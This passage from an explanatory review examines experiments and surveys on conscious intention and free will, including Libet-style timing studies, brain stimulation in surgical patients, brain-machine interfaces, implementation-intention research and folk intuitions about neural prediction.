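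At face value, the result is a correlation between the LRP and awareness, so the LRP might lead to the intention, or something earlier might produce both. The gap also varies by about 160 ms between the two halves, so awareness does not follow the LRP at a fixed delay. In 2013, Alexander Schlegel and colleagues repeated the experiment with more participants and found that, within individuals, neither signal began earlier when W was earlier.

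### Predicting choices before people report them

Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues (2008) used a brain scanner to examine brain activity from longer before a decision. Fourteen people watched letters that changed twice a second and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. They then indicated which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The experimenters trained a computer program to predict from patterns of brain activity which button each person would choose.

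Patterns at the front of the brain and in the parietal cortex predicted the choice up to about 7 seconds before people reported making it. Scanners detect changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind nerve activity by a few seconds, so the activity may have begun 10 seconds before the report. This lead is about twenty times as long as Libet's, and Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington are among those impressed by it (*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, 2018).

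But the predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. For two equally likely buttons, that is about 3 per cent of the information needed to know which one a person will press. The brain may contain more information than a scanner can detect, but the experiment did not show that the choice had already been made, because a slight leaning towards one button would produce the same result. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) found that in a similar task, they could predict a person's next choice about as well from previous choices alone.

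If the early activity did influence the choice, it did so weakly, and later events, including the conscious decision, could still have made a large difference. The result therefore doesn't refute Balaguer's view of torn decisions, which requires only that nothing beforehand determines which option the person takes.

Recordings from single nerve cells give much better predictions, but over a shorter period. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, studied 12 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. While the patients did Libet's task, the electrodes recorded 1,019 "units", each a nerve cell or a small cluster of cells. Of the 760 units in the medial frontal lobe, 17 per cent fired faster or slower before W, compared with 8 per cent of those in the temporal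 lobe.

A computer program then had to distinguish activity shortly before W from baseline activity 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before W. With 256 units from the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, it was more than 80 per cent accurate 700 ms before W. The experimenters had recorded these units in different patients and combined them as if they came from one brain. In a session where they recorded 37 units together, accuracy was about 73 per cent at 500 ms before W.

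This is strong evidence that something in the brain changes before people report wanting to move, but weaker evidence that the change commits them to moving. Every recording ended in a key press, so the study didn't test whether the program could distinguish a build-up that led to a movement from one that faded away. Schurger and colleagues argue that fluctuations would also make late activity distinguishable from early activity under these conditions.

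The recordings also can't separate activity that leads to awareness from activity that leads to movement. W came only 193 ms before the key press on average, and the time at which units changed their firing correlated about equally well with both (0.48 for W and 0.49 for the press). The units' activity could therefore contribute to the conscious intention, which then leads to the movement, or it could contribute to the intention and the movement separately.

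### Choices with consequences

In all these experiments, it made no difference when people moved or which button they pressed. Mele and Waller had objected to generalising from such choices. Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik (2019) tested this objection in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. Participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a key to choose one. On some trials, their choice could lead to a real donation of $1,000 to the charity they preferred. On others, both charities would receive the same amount whichever one they picked.

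A normal RP preceded the arbitrary choices but not the choices that mattered. Because the movements were the same, the brain apparently does not have to produce an RP before every voluntary key press. Maoz and his co-authors suggest that fluctuations settle a choice only when the person has no reason to prefer one option over another, which fits the accumulator model.

The result undermines generalizing from Libet's students to people who make important decisions. It doesn't show that consciousness causes important decisions, because the experimenters did not time awareness, and other brain activity must have led to the choices. An RP might also have been present but hidden by brain activity from weighing the charities.

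### How accurate the reports are

Libet used skin pulses to estimate his students' errors with the clock, and later researchers have done the same with sounds and other events. *Decoding time from space* collects the results. In a study by Miller and colleagues, each person's average error in timing a sound fell between 40 ms too early and 33 ms too late. A typical person's errors had a standard deviation of about 111 ms across trials. Across studies, the average error for a sound ranged from 166 ms too early to 95 ms too late.

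The random part of this error matters little. If individual reports of W have a standard deviation of 111 ms, the average of 40 reports has a standard error of about 18 ms. A constant bias is more serious, because averaging does not remove it. But the bias would have to be at least 350 ms, about twice the largest of these average errors, for the conscious intention to have come before the RP.

An urge may be harder to time than a sound. Miller and colleagues found that people placed 10 to 15 per cent of their decisions after the key press that was supposed to result from them. People also report a W closer to the movement when the clock has a faster pointer or fewer markings on its dial. Since changing the clock presumably does not change when people want to move, W must partly depend on how they use the clock.

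Haggard considers the usual explanation for such errors, that people perceive events they are attending to as earlier than other events. He cites estimates of this effect between 12 and 70 ms, far too small to remove the gap. But he allows that people might report the middle of an extended intention, much as Ringo suggested they might report the peak of an urge.

Some experimenters have shifted W, the reported time of the decision, with events that came after the movement. William Banks and Eve Isham (2009) played a beep between 5 and 60 ms after people pressed a button, which made the press seem to happen later than it did. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. In a second experiment, participants watched their own hand on video. When Banks and Isham delayed the picture by 120 ms, W moved 44 ms later.

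The beep came too late to change when people decided, so Banks and Isham, like Pockett, think that people largely infer W afterwards from the apparent time of the movement. Their second experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because W moved by only about a third of the video's delay. People's reports may also depend on a memory of the urge or on other evidence that the video did not alter.

Hakwan Lau and colleagues (2007) changed W by applying a magnetic pulse over the pre-supplementary motor area, either just after a movement or 200 ms later. People then reported a slightly earlier time for their intention, and a slightly later time for the movement, than they otherwise did. The shifts were small compared with Libet's gap, but they show that people's reports of when they intended to move depend partly on brain activity after the movement.

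Kong, Barlerin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, put 25 people in a virtual-reality version of Libet's experiment. When a tone followed the key press by 250 ms, participants reported both the press and the decision as closer to the tone, which matches the earlier findings. When no tone followed, the early RP was larger if participants had to report when they decided than if they had to report when they pressed the key. Asking for W can apparently change the RP, which is a problem for comparing the two as Libet did.

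Like the evidence Pockett cites, these shifts in W suggest that the reports are inaccurate, not that the intention has no effect. People who work out the time of a decision from the time of the movement will place the two close together, however early they decided.

Fried and colleagues used their recordings to try to limit how large the error in W could be. They shifted each W by a chosen amount and counted how many units still changed their firing before it. The data were compatible with shifts of up to about 200 ms, but not several hundred. This test assumes that the units are connected with awareness. If they are connected only with the movement, shifting W away from the movement would have much the same effect, however inaccurate W was.

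Reviews of the literature support a limited conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues describe an analysis of 48 studies that used Libet's method, nearly all of which reported brain activity before awareness. But the studies' methods varied widely, their results conflicted on how the RP relates to W, and some drew conclusions about the RP without measuring it. The pooled estimate by Braun and colleagues has a similar weakness because few studies measured both the RP and W.

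### Asking people before they move

Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett (2008) timed intention without the clock. People moved a finger whenever they liked while tones sounded at random times. If they heard a tone when they were already intending to move, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise they had to ignore the tone.

People who heard a tone while intending to move would cancel the movement. The experimenters therefore expected a period with few tones before the movements people did make. This period began, on average, about 1.4 seconds before the movement. Tones just before the movement were common again, because they came too late for people to stop.

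On this measure, people could become aware of an intention more than a second earlier than W suggests. In most participants, the RP still began before that awareness. But there was much more time for a veto, and people evidently could use it, since they did cancel movements. The result doesn't show that the intention would have caused the movement if no tone had sounded. The tone may also have prompted people to look for an intention and notice a faint readiness to move that they would otherwise have missed.

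Later experimenters interrupted people and asked whether they had been preparing to move. Some experimenters found an RP before the interruption only when people said yes, which suggested that the RP is connected with conscious intention after all. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, suspected that some of these people had been too close to moving to stop. They told 24 participants to press a key whenever they felt like it after roughly 3 seconds, but not to move if they heard a tone. A key press within 200 ms after the tone counted as a failure to stop.

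After Gavenas and colleagues set these failures aside, the RP before the tone was the same whether or not people said they had been preparing. The data from the 20 participants with a usable RP were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. When they put the failures back among the "yes" answers, an RP-like shift reappeared, which may explain the earlier results.

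They also compared their data with computer models. If the RP began with an unconscious decision, and people who had passed that point answered "yes", the activity should have differed between "yes" and "no" answers. The ballistic model also predicted this difference. The accumulator model matched the data, but only if people were assumed to base their answer on how the activity changes in the 200 ms *after* the tone. On this account, the answer is partly a result of being asked, because people don't check whether they are moving towards the threshold until then.

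This is the best recent evidence for the accumulator model over competing models, though it depends on an assumption about how people answer that needs to be tested separately. The experiment also did not find one of the patterns Schurger had reported in 2018, a larger RP after short waits than after long ones. The "yes" answers are also hard to explain using Libet's figures. If people become aware of an urge only about 200 ms before they move, nearly everyone who was aware of one should have been unable to stop, yet participants stopped and said "yes" after about 27 per cent of the tones.

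Gavenas and colleagues did find that beta waves, which usually weaken before a movement, differed between the answers. Shortly before the tone, they were weaker over the motor cortex opposite the moving hand when people said they had been preparing. That activity may be closer to what people are aware of than the RP is, but a correlation with reports can't show whether it causes the awareness, the movement or both.

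*Neural mechanisms of awareness of action* (2026) compares moves that players of a sliding-block game were aware of making with moves they were not. A negative shift began about 600 ms before both kinds of move, and its size did not differ significantly between them. The shift was further back on the head than the usual RP, so the two may not be the same signal. If they are related, much the same preparation can lead to a movement with or without awareness, which would make the RP a poor guide to when a conscious intention begins. It would also suggest that simple movements like these don't require awareness, though awareness could still make a difference when present.

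## Brain stimulation, patients and experiments on planning

Recordings of the readiness potential (RP) and reports of W, the time of wanting to move, can show which comes first, but not what would have happened without the conscious intention. To find that out, researchers have to change the intention, the awareness or the movement and see whether the others change too. Neurosurgeons can sometimes do this by stimulating the brain with an electrode. In some patients, brain damage has partly separated the three, and psychologists can ask some people to make a plan and others not to.

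### Movements and urges from an electrode

The brain feels no pain when a surgeon touches it, so some patients stay awake during brain surgery while the surgeon stimulates the cortex to find out which parts to spare. Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated on more than a thousand patients this way. When he stimulated the primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, a patient's hand might move. He often asked patients about these movements, and by his account they answered, "I didn't do that. You did."

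In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), Penfield wrote that he knew of no place in the cortex where stimulation would make a patient decide something. He took this as a reason to think that the mind is separate from the brain, since stimulation could apparently move a patient's hand without making the patient decide to move it. But failing to find such a place is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially if the effect appears only in a few regions or at low currents.

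Itzhak Fried, who later recorded single nerve cells during Libet's task, found something closer to willing in a different region. In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) stimulated 299 sites in 13 patients with epilepsy. The sites were on the facing inner surfaces of the two halves of the brain, and many were in the supplementary motor area (SMA). The electrodes stayed in place for several days, so the patients were not on the operating table during testing. The patients named pictures on cards while the experimenters applied current for up to five seconds and raised its strength in small steps.

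Stimulation had some effect at 129 sites and moved part of the body at 81 of them. At 15 sites in four patients, it produced an urge to make a particular movement or a feeling that one was about to happen. At six sites in three patients, it produced the feeling of a movement that nobody could see. Fried and colleagues often got these responses only at currents just below those that cause movement, which may be why earlier surgeons missed them. The urges are also uncommon. In a later series of 452 stimulations of the same region, patients reported an urge without a movement only twice.

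*From Freedom From to Freedom To* reports that, unlike Penfield's patients, people sometimes regard a movement as their own when a surgeon produces it by stimulating the SMA or the area in front of it. A surgeon can therefore cause both a movement and the patient's impression of having made it.

*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (2021) uses Fried's results to argue against Wegner. On its account, activity in the SMA rises like a wave before a willed action. The urge accompanies the front of the wave, and the crest sets off the movement. The urge would then be part of the preparation for the action, not a delayed display of a decision made elsewhere.

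Fried's observations only partly fit this account. In one patient, a current of 4 milliamps produced an "urge to move right leg inward", but 5 milliamps at the same site rotated the right shoulder. At some other sites, a stronger current produced no movement at all. If an urge were the beginning of a movement, more current should usually complete the movement the patient felt like making. These cases don't refute the account, because a stronger current may also reach other nerve cells. But it remains possible that the current was a common cause, producing the urge and the movement separately.

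Surgery provides some further evidence that the SMA helps to start movements. Patients who lose it usually make far fewer spontaneous movements, although most recover within weeks. But the lost tissue did more than produce urges, so the loss of movement can't show that the urges themselves helped to start movements.

### Intention without movement, and movement without awareness

For *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery to remove tumours. According to Jarrett's *In search of the conscious will* (2009), the surgeons stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, in three patients and the premotor cortex, further forward, in four.

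Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex gave patients a strong intention and desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left inferior parietal cortex made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had made these movements, although sensors on their muscles detected no activity. One patient first said he wanted to lick his lips and then, after a stronger current, said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

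Premotor stimulation had almost the opposite result. Patients moved their mouths or limbs and firmly denied having moved. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) describes a man who bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm. When the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no.

The parietal results weaken Penfield's argument, because stimulating the right place can make patients feel a desire to act that seems like their own. Yong reports that the parietal patients used words such as "will" and "desire" without prompting, whereas the urges in Fried's patients felt irrepressible, as if they went beyond the patients' own will. Interactionist dualists can still say that the brain supplies desires and the mind decides what to do about them. In Mele's terms, someone who feels a desire to lick his lips may not yet be settled on doing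 it, so the stimulation may have produced a desire but not an intention.

The parietal patients show that a conscious desire to move is not enough to produce a movement, and the premotor patients show that some movements don't require one. Intentions could still cause movements when the brain is not being stimulated, which neither result tests. Similarly, a car's engine drives the wheels on the road, even though a mechanic can run the engine in neutral or turn the wheels by hand with the engine off.

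*Free will debates* (2010) raises two other difficulties. The parietal cortex might make people aware of an intention that began elsewhere, perhaps in frontal areas that the surgeons didn't stimulate. The surgeons also didn't test whether patients could distinguish intentions produced by the current from their own. If they easily could, the artificial experience would be a poorer guide to ordinary intentions.

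*Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2010) describes an attempt to produce sensations of movement without surgery, using magnetic pulses to the scalp. People felt such sensations when the pulses targeted motor and premotor areas, but not when they targeted the parietal cortex. This doesn't directly contradict Desmurget's result, because the target was mostly in a different part of the parietal cortex and the pulses lasted half a second instead of four seconds. One of Desmurget's patients was stimulated close to that target, but had a tumour nearby, which might have changed how the surrounding cortex was organised.

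A later experiment, reported in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions* (2020), made it easier to check whether patients notice what their hands are doing. During surgery, 12 patients with tumours in the left side of the brain repeatedly turned and handled a small cylinder with their right hand. Eight of them also said aloud, while doing so, whether the movement was going normally. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or the area that processes touch stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that it had stopped.

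The comparison with the touch area shows that a sudden interruption doesn't by itself make people lose track of their hand. The running commentary also makes it less likely that patients noticed the interruption and then forgot it. But the experiment is about awareness of moving, and a patient can presumably still intend to handle a cylinder after the hand has stopped.

Small groups like these can show that something is possible. One man who moves his arm and sincerely denies it shows that such a movement can occur without reportable awareness. But small groups are much less useful for estimating how often this happens or determining whether healthy people's brains work the same way. Fried and colleagues thought epilepsy was unlikely to explain their results, because they often got responses far from the source of the seizures and without abnormal electrical activity afterwards. Surgeons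 also choose where to put electrodes for medical reasons, so large parts of the brain remain untested.

### Patients who notice their intentions late

Brain damage can change awareness for months or years, long enough for experimenters to run Libet's task in full. In *Altered awareness of voluntary action after damage to the parietal cortex*, Sirigu, Daprati and colleagues (2004) found that patients with parietal damage could report when they started to move but not when they first became aware of intending to. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, performed like healthy people.

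*Neural correlates of intention*, a review of this research by Gilron, Simon and Mukamel, reports that the parietal patients placed their intention about 55 ms before the button press, compared with about 240 ms for the cerebellar patients. All the groups timed the press itself to within about 20 ms, so the parietal patients didn't have a general problem with the clock. But an intention may be harder to time than a button press, and damage that makes someone less attentive to their own states could make it even harder.

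The parietal patients pressed the button whenever they chose, even though they noticed their intention late. A simple voluntary movement therefore apparently does not require early awareness of the intention. This counts against the claim that awareness always helps cause such movements, but not against the claim that the intention causes them. On Rosenthal's theory, damage might delay the thought about an intention without changing the intention.

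Libet's account implies that a person who becomes aware of an urge 55 ms before moving has almost no time to veto it. Experimenters could test this by asking patients with parietal damage to cancel some of their own movements. If the patients cancelled as well as other people, holding back a movement would not depend on the early awareness that Libet thought made it possible.

The patients' brain recordings are a problem for premise 2 of the timing argument, which treats the start of the RP as the start of the processes that lead to the movement. When the parietal patients had to report their intention, their RP was drastically reduced, but they still pressed the button. Part of the RP may instead reflect attention to one's own intention. That would fit Kong and colleagues' finding that the early RP is larger when people have to report when they decided.

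Studies of tics, the sudden movements made by people with Tourette syndrome, also suggest that the RP is connected with acting voluntarily. In a 1981 experiment that Gilron and colleagues describe, five of six patients had no RP before their tics, but an RP began about half a second before they deliberately imitated the same movements. In a 1996 experiment, three of five patients showed a similar pattern. Since the tics and the imitations looked alike, the RP probably depended on how the movements came about.

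In anarchic hand syndrome, a hand performs purposeful actions that the patient denies intending and may try to stop with the other hand. Frédéric Assal and colleagues scanned one such patient, who had had a stroke in the right parietal lobe. A network of motor and frontal regions became more active when the patient moved the left hand voluntarily, but only the right primary motor cortex became more active when the hand moved on its own.

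These comparisons show that different brain activity precedes wanted and unwanted movements. They don't isolate the effect of awareness, because a person who deliberately imitates a tic also has a goal, chooses a moment and pays attention, and any of these could explain the RP. In the sliding-block experiment, much the same negative shift preceded noticed and unnoticed moves, which suggests that such signals may depend more on whether a movement is voluntary than on awareness.

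### Changing the link with a brain–machine interface

A brain–machine interface records brain activity and uses it to control a device. For a person with paralysis, it can replace the broken connection between brain and muscle with one that experimenters can switch on and off.

Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, worked with a tetraplegic man who had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. A computer program learned to recognise the activity when he tried to close his hand. It then electrically stimulated his forearm muscles, which closed his hand around a ball, and a tone followed 300 ms later. He chose when to act, watched a clock like Libet's and reported the time of his intention, his movement or the tone.

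In some trials, the experimenters closed his hand at arbitrary moments when he had not tried to close it. In others, the program detected his attempt but did not move his hand, and he still heard the tone. The table gives his average reports, in milliseconds before the hand moved or would have moved.

| What happened | Reported time of intention | Reported time of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, movement and tone | 597 | 526 |
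| Movement and tone, no intention | — | 355 |
| Intention and tone, no movement | 796 | — |

He placed his intention about 200 ms earlier when no movement followed it. Banks and Isham had changed W with a late beep or a delayed picture, but here the experimenters removed the movement itself, which they couldn't do in people with intact nerves. If moving had the same effect on Libet's students, they placed their intentions about 200 ms too late, and the 350 ms gap would shrink to about 150 ms. One man is weak evidence for this, especially since he placed his movements and the tones about half a second too early.

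In trials without movement, his motor cortex also began to fire more strongly, on average about 14 ms after the reported time of the intention. Noel and colleagues estimate that the two times match to within about 120 ms, and conclude that the experience of intending largely coincides with the firing. But if his reports of intention were also half a second too early, he actually became aware of intending well after the firing began, so the match depends on leaving his reports uncorrected.

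Unlike recordings from healthy people, this experiment leaves no doubt that the firing caused the movement, because engineers built the link between them. If the firing is part of the neural basis of the man's intention, scientific epiphenomenalism, as Mele defines it, is false in the man's case. But the firing could also be a motor command that the intention produced, or one that arose alongside the intention, and the timing doesn't settle which. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* adds healthy participants who used an interface with scalp electrodes, but its recordings from inside the brain also come from a single tetraplegic user.

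Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, found that activity in the parietal cortex encoded a coming movement before participants reported the urge to make it. When an interface used this activity to control a device directly, the device acted before participants were ready, although a different decoder could correct the problem.

This is better evidence of specific early activity than the weak predictions from brain scanners, because the signal was good enough to operate a machine. It supports Schlosser's version of the timing argument, which requires only an unconscious process specific to the coming movement. But the device acted before the participants were ready to. In an intact nervous system, the same activity evidently doesn't produce a movement straight away, and the conscious intention may occur in the meantime.

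The recordings came from the upper part of the parietal cortex, while Desmurget's patients felt a desire to move after stimulation of the lower part. In Caltech's *New Insights into the Neuroscience Behind Conscious Awareness of Choice*, Richard Andersen, one of the researchers, speculates that the lower part monitors movements planned in the upper part and produces the awareness of them. If information travelled only from the upper part to the lower, this would be a version of what Nahmias calls modular epiphenomenalism. If the lower part also sent signals back, awareness could still affect whether the plan went ahead.

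### If-then plans

Psychologists have more direct evidence about intentions that people form well before they act. Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal intention, such as "I intend to exercise more", from an implementation intention, which specifies when, where and how to act, such as "If it is Monday at six, then I will go to the pool." Experimenters can randomly assign people to form implementation intentions.

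In an experiment that Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter published in 1997, students agreed to write a report within two days of Christmas Eve about how they had spent it. Half of them also chose a time and place to write it. About three quarters of the students with a plan finished on time, compared with about a third of the others. In a study by Sheina Orbell and colleagues, all the women who had planned when and where to examine their breasts did so within a month, compared with 53 per cent of women who intended to but had made no such plan.

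Making any plan, even an unrelated one, might put people in a more diligent mood. Another experiment controlled for this with patients withdrawing from opiates, who had to write a short CV by the end of the day. Some planned when and where to write it, and others planned when and where to have lunch. Eighty per cent of the first group finished the CV, compared with none of the second, though the groups were small.

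In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations between the groups' averages. If half of people would complete a task without a plan, an effect of this size means that about 74 per cent would complete it with one. The effect in the Christmas experiment was larger. In a 2024 analysis of 642 tests, effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome.

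Mele regards this research as impressive evidence that conscious intentions, or their physical correlates, are sometimes among the causes of the actions people intend. If they were never causes, getting a random half of a group to form a conscious intention should not affect how many of them carry out the action. Random assignment rules out the explanation that more conscientious people both made plans and finished their reports.

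These are distal intentions, like the students' agreement to take part in Libet's experiment, so the result doesn't show that an urge 200 ms before a wrist movement has any effect. But it does count strongly against generalising from Libet or Wegner to the claim that conscious intentions never influence behaviour.

A sceptic can object that the plan works because of its content and not because it is conscious. The experiments compare people who have a detailed plan with people who don't, and include nobody who has the same plan without being aware of it. Specifying a time and place might help by linking a situation to a response in memory, and that link might work just as well if the person had acquired it unconsciously. The instruction could even produce the link and the conscious plan separately, in which case the conscious plan would have no effect on what the person does.

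Gollwitzer's own explanation gives this objection some support. He thinks an if-then plan makes people quicker to notice the situation they have chosen, and lets them respond automatically when that situation arises. Ute Bayer, Gollwitzer and others reported in 2009 that such plans sped up people's responses even when the cues appeared too briefly for them to see consciously. Awareness of the plan may therefore have little effect by the time a person acts.

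Conscious thought might still be necessary earlier, when a student checks that Boxing Day morning is free and that there will be somewhere quiet to write. According to Levy, the role of consciousness is to bring information together in this way. To test the idea, experimenters would need to find out whether people can form an equally useful plan without being aware of the instruction or the considerations behind their choice.

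Mele's point that no experiment could separate an intention from its physical correlate doesn't answer the sceptic, because awareness of a plan may have a different neural basis from the plan itself. On a theory like Rosenthal's, the two bases are distinct, so an experimenter could in principle disrupt the awareness and leave the plan intact. If people who had lost awareness of their plans still wrote their reports on time, the plans would have caused the writing without needing to be conscious at the time.

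## Surveys of what people believe about decisions and the brain

Experiments on brain stimulation and planning can help show what conscious intentions do, but not whether Libet's result contradicts what people ordinarily believe. Libet thought it did, and wrote in 1999 that the definition of free will behind his experiments was "in accord with common views". Misirlisoy and Haggard, in a passage that Fischborn quotes, likewise trace the ordinary concept of free will to the experience of consciously deciding on an action before carrying it out.

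People may believe that a conscious decision normally comes before the brain activity that produces a movement. They may also believe that a decision is free only if it comes before that activity. Someone can hold the first belief without the second. Most surveys ask what people think freedom requires, not what they think normally happens.

### Jill and the brain scanner

*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) asked people about a future in which neuroscientists can predict every decision from earlier brain activity. In the scenario, a woman named Jill wears a lightweight scanning cap for a month. On election day, before she is aware of making any decision, the neuroscientists predict from her brain activity that she will decide to vote for Green for Governor, and she does. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they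 predict that too. The fictional neuroscientists are always right, whereas real predictions from brain scans were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson report the responses of 122 Georgia State University students to a version of this story, which ends with the statement that all human mental activity is entirely based on brain activity. Even so, 91 per cent agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90 per cent agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12 per cent agreed that people would not have free will if the technology existed.

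Eighty per cent of the students thought the scanner could exist. To check whether people would grant Jill free will whatever the story was, the researchers gave another 166 participants a version in which the neuroscientists could alter Jill's brain activity and change her vote without her noticing. About 80 per cent said she lacked free will when the neuroscientists changed her vote.

Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter found a similar pattern when they emphasised that the mind is physical, and when they replaced the neuroscientists with mind-readers in a story that suggested dualism. They conclude that people don't tie free will to a particular view of mind and brain. Nahmias and Thompson call this outlook "theory-lite", meaning that people firmly believe that they make choices and control their actions, but aren't committed to any account of the underlying processes.

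People's answers depend heavily on how researchers describe those processes, though. In an earlier study that Levy discusses, Nahmias and his colleagues described people whose decisions were completely determined by past events. A strong majority of respondents considered these people free when the immediate causes were described as thoughts and plans, but fewer than 20 per cent did when they were described as neural processes.

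Nahmias and Thompson explain the difference by "causal competition". People are reluctant to hold someone responsible if they think that something other than the person's reasons fully caused the action. When an action is described in terms of chemical reactions, the person's reasons seem to play no part in causing it, whereas readers of Jill's story can suppose that the scanner detects her reasons. Only 21 per cent of the students agreed that her reasons had no effect on what she did.

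If this explanation is right, people don't mind that brain activity comes first as long as it doesn't seem to replace the person's own thinking. Someone who hears that "your brain had already decided" may well imagine that brain activity replaced their own thinking, even though Libet's measurements don't show that.

### Whether people accept the story

If respondents don't accept that the predictions are perfect, their answers can't show that they think free will is compatible with perfect prediction. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter acknowledged that many of their participants might not have taken in this detail. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, tested this in six experiments, starting with the same voting stories. In the first experiment, 94 per cent of those who read about prediction said that Jill chose freely,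 and everyone who read about altered brain activity said that she did not.

Rose and colleagues then asked what else Jill could have done. In a later experiment, Jill chose which hand to press a button with instead of voting, which is closer to Libet's task. The table gives the percentage who answered yes, counting only people who called Jill free when the scientists predicted her choice, or unfree when the scientists altered it.

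| Question | Vote predicted | Vote altered | Button press predicted | Button press altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could she have acted differently after the brain activity occurred? | 69 | 12 | 24 | 29 |
| Could she have acted differently when she became aware of what she was going to do? | 81 | 26 | 51 | 22 |
| Could she have changed her mind at that point? | 84 | 21 | 62 | 28 |
| Was she aware of her choice when the brain activity occurred? | 43 | 38 | 18 | 10 |

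Most people who called Jill free in the voting story thought that she could still have voted differently after the brain activity. Rose and colleagues argue that this contradicts the story, in which the scientists' predictions are always right, because a different vote would have made the prediction wrong. They think people already believe that free choices are undetermined and read this belief into the story, an effect they call "intrusion". People who do this don't imagine that Jill's brain activity settled her vote, so their answers don't show that they would call her free if it did.

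But "could have" is ambiguous. A driver who turned left may say she could have turned right, meaning only that the road was clear and she would have if she had wanted to. That is true even if a friend correctly predicted she would turn left. Rose and colleagues tried to exclude this reading by asking whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the other hand. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 5.2 when the scientists predicted her choice and 3.1 when they altered it. This is their best evidence, though only 68 people took part.

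In the last experiment, people imagined that the universe was recreated as it was just before Jill decided, and estimated the chance that she would now use her other hand. When the scientists only predicted her choice, 69 per cent gave an answer other than 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests they thought the choice was undetermined. But 48 per cent did so even when the scientists interfered with her choice. Some of these people may have found the question confusing or thought the scientists might choose differently the second time.

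The button story fits the theory of intrusion less well. Only 24 per cent of those who called Jill free said that she could have used her other hand after the brain activity. The rest apparently thought that she chose freely even though her brain activity had already settled which hand she would use. Yet about half the group said that she could have switched hands when she became aware of her choice, which happened later. Taken literally, these answers conflict, but perhaps people think of awareness as a chance to intervene, much as Libet thought of the veto.

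The question about awareness comes closest to testing what people believe about timing. In the voting story, 43 per cent of those who called Jill free said that she was already aware of her choice when the brain activity occurred, although they had read that she was not. They may have assumed that brain activity and awareness occur together, or that most voters decide well before election day. Far fewer people made this mistake about the button, so most could accept that awareness came after the brain activity when told that it did.

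### Conscious wanting and belief in the soul

Deutschländer (2018), in *Alltagsintuitionen zur Willensfreiheit*, tested whether people think a conscious want must come before a free action. He asked 471 people, recruited through a Berlin university's mailing list, to rate how free simple actions were on a five-point scale. In one story, Matthias becomes aware that he wants to drink a glass of water and then drinks it. In another, he drinks it without thinking about anything and realises only afterwards that he had wanted to all along. The table averages the ratings across the water stories and a similar set about reading a book.

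| What the person wants | Aware of this before acting | Aware of this only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| To do the action | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Neither to do it nor to avoid it | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Not to do the action | 2.7 | 2.8 |

People gave the highest ratings to actions that followed a conscious want, which supports Libet's view of how people ordinarily think. But they still rated actions that followed an unconscious want above the middle of the scale, and they rated actions that followed conscious indifference nearly as high as those that followed a conscious want. Deutschländer suggests that people may mainly require that the person not want to avoid the action. His stories also don't mention the brain. In addition, Matthias notices his unconscious want only after drinking, whereas Libet's students noticed theirs before they moved.

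Mele and Waller objected that arbitrary wrist movements are poor examples of free action. Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019), in *Responsibility Without Freedom?*, found that ordinary people count such actions as free even when they are spontaneous, involve little choice and have no consequences. People judged responsibility differently, so Vierkant and his co-authors conclude that Libet-style experiments have no bearing on responsibility. Ota cites related research in which people associated freedom more with proximal intentions (to act now) than with distal ones (to act later). Philosophers who locate the participants' freedom in their earlier agreement to take part therefore can't assume that ordinary people agree with them.

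One defence against the dualism charge is that Libet was attacking a dualist idea that ordinary people hold. Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes (2019) surveyed 900 people in each of two countries for *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*.

| Belief | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | 82% | 85% |
| Dualism | 76% | 88% |
| Determinism | 31% | 59% |

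People who believed more strongly in dualism tended to believe more strongly in free will, although in the United States dualism accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in belief in free will. The dualism scale also covers the view that the mind can't be reduced to the brain, which some physicalists accept, so it probably overstates how many people believe in a separate soul. Even a convinced dualist may expect brain activity to come before the conscious intention, as Swinburne does in Libet's task.

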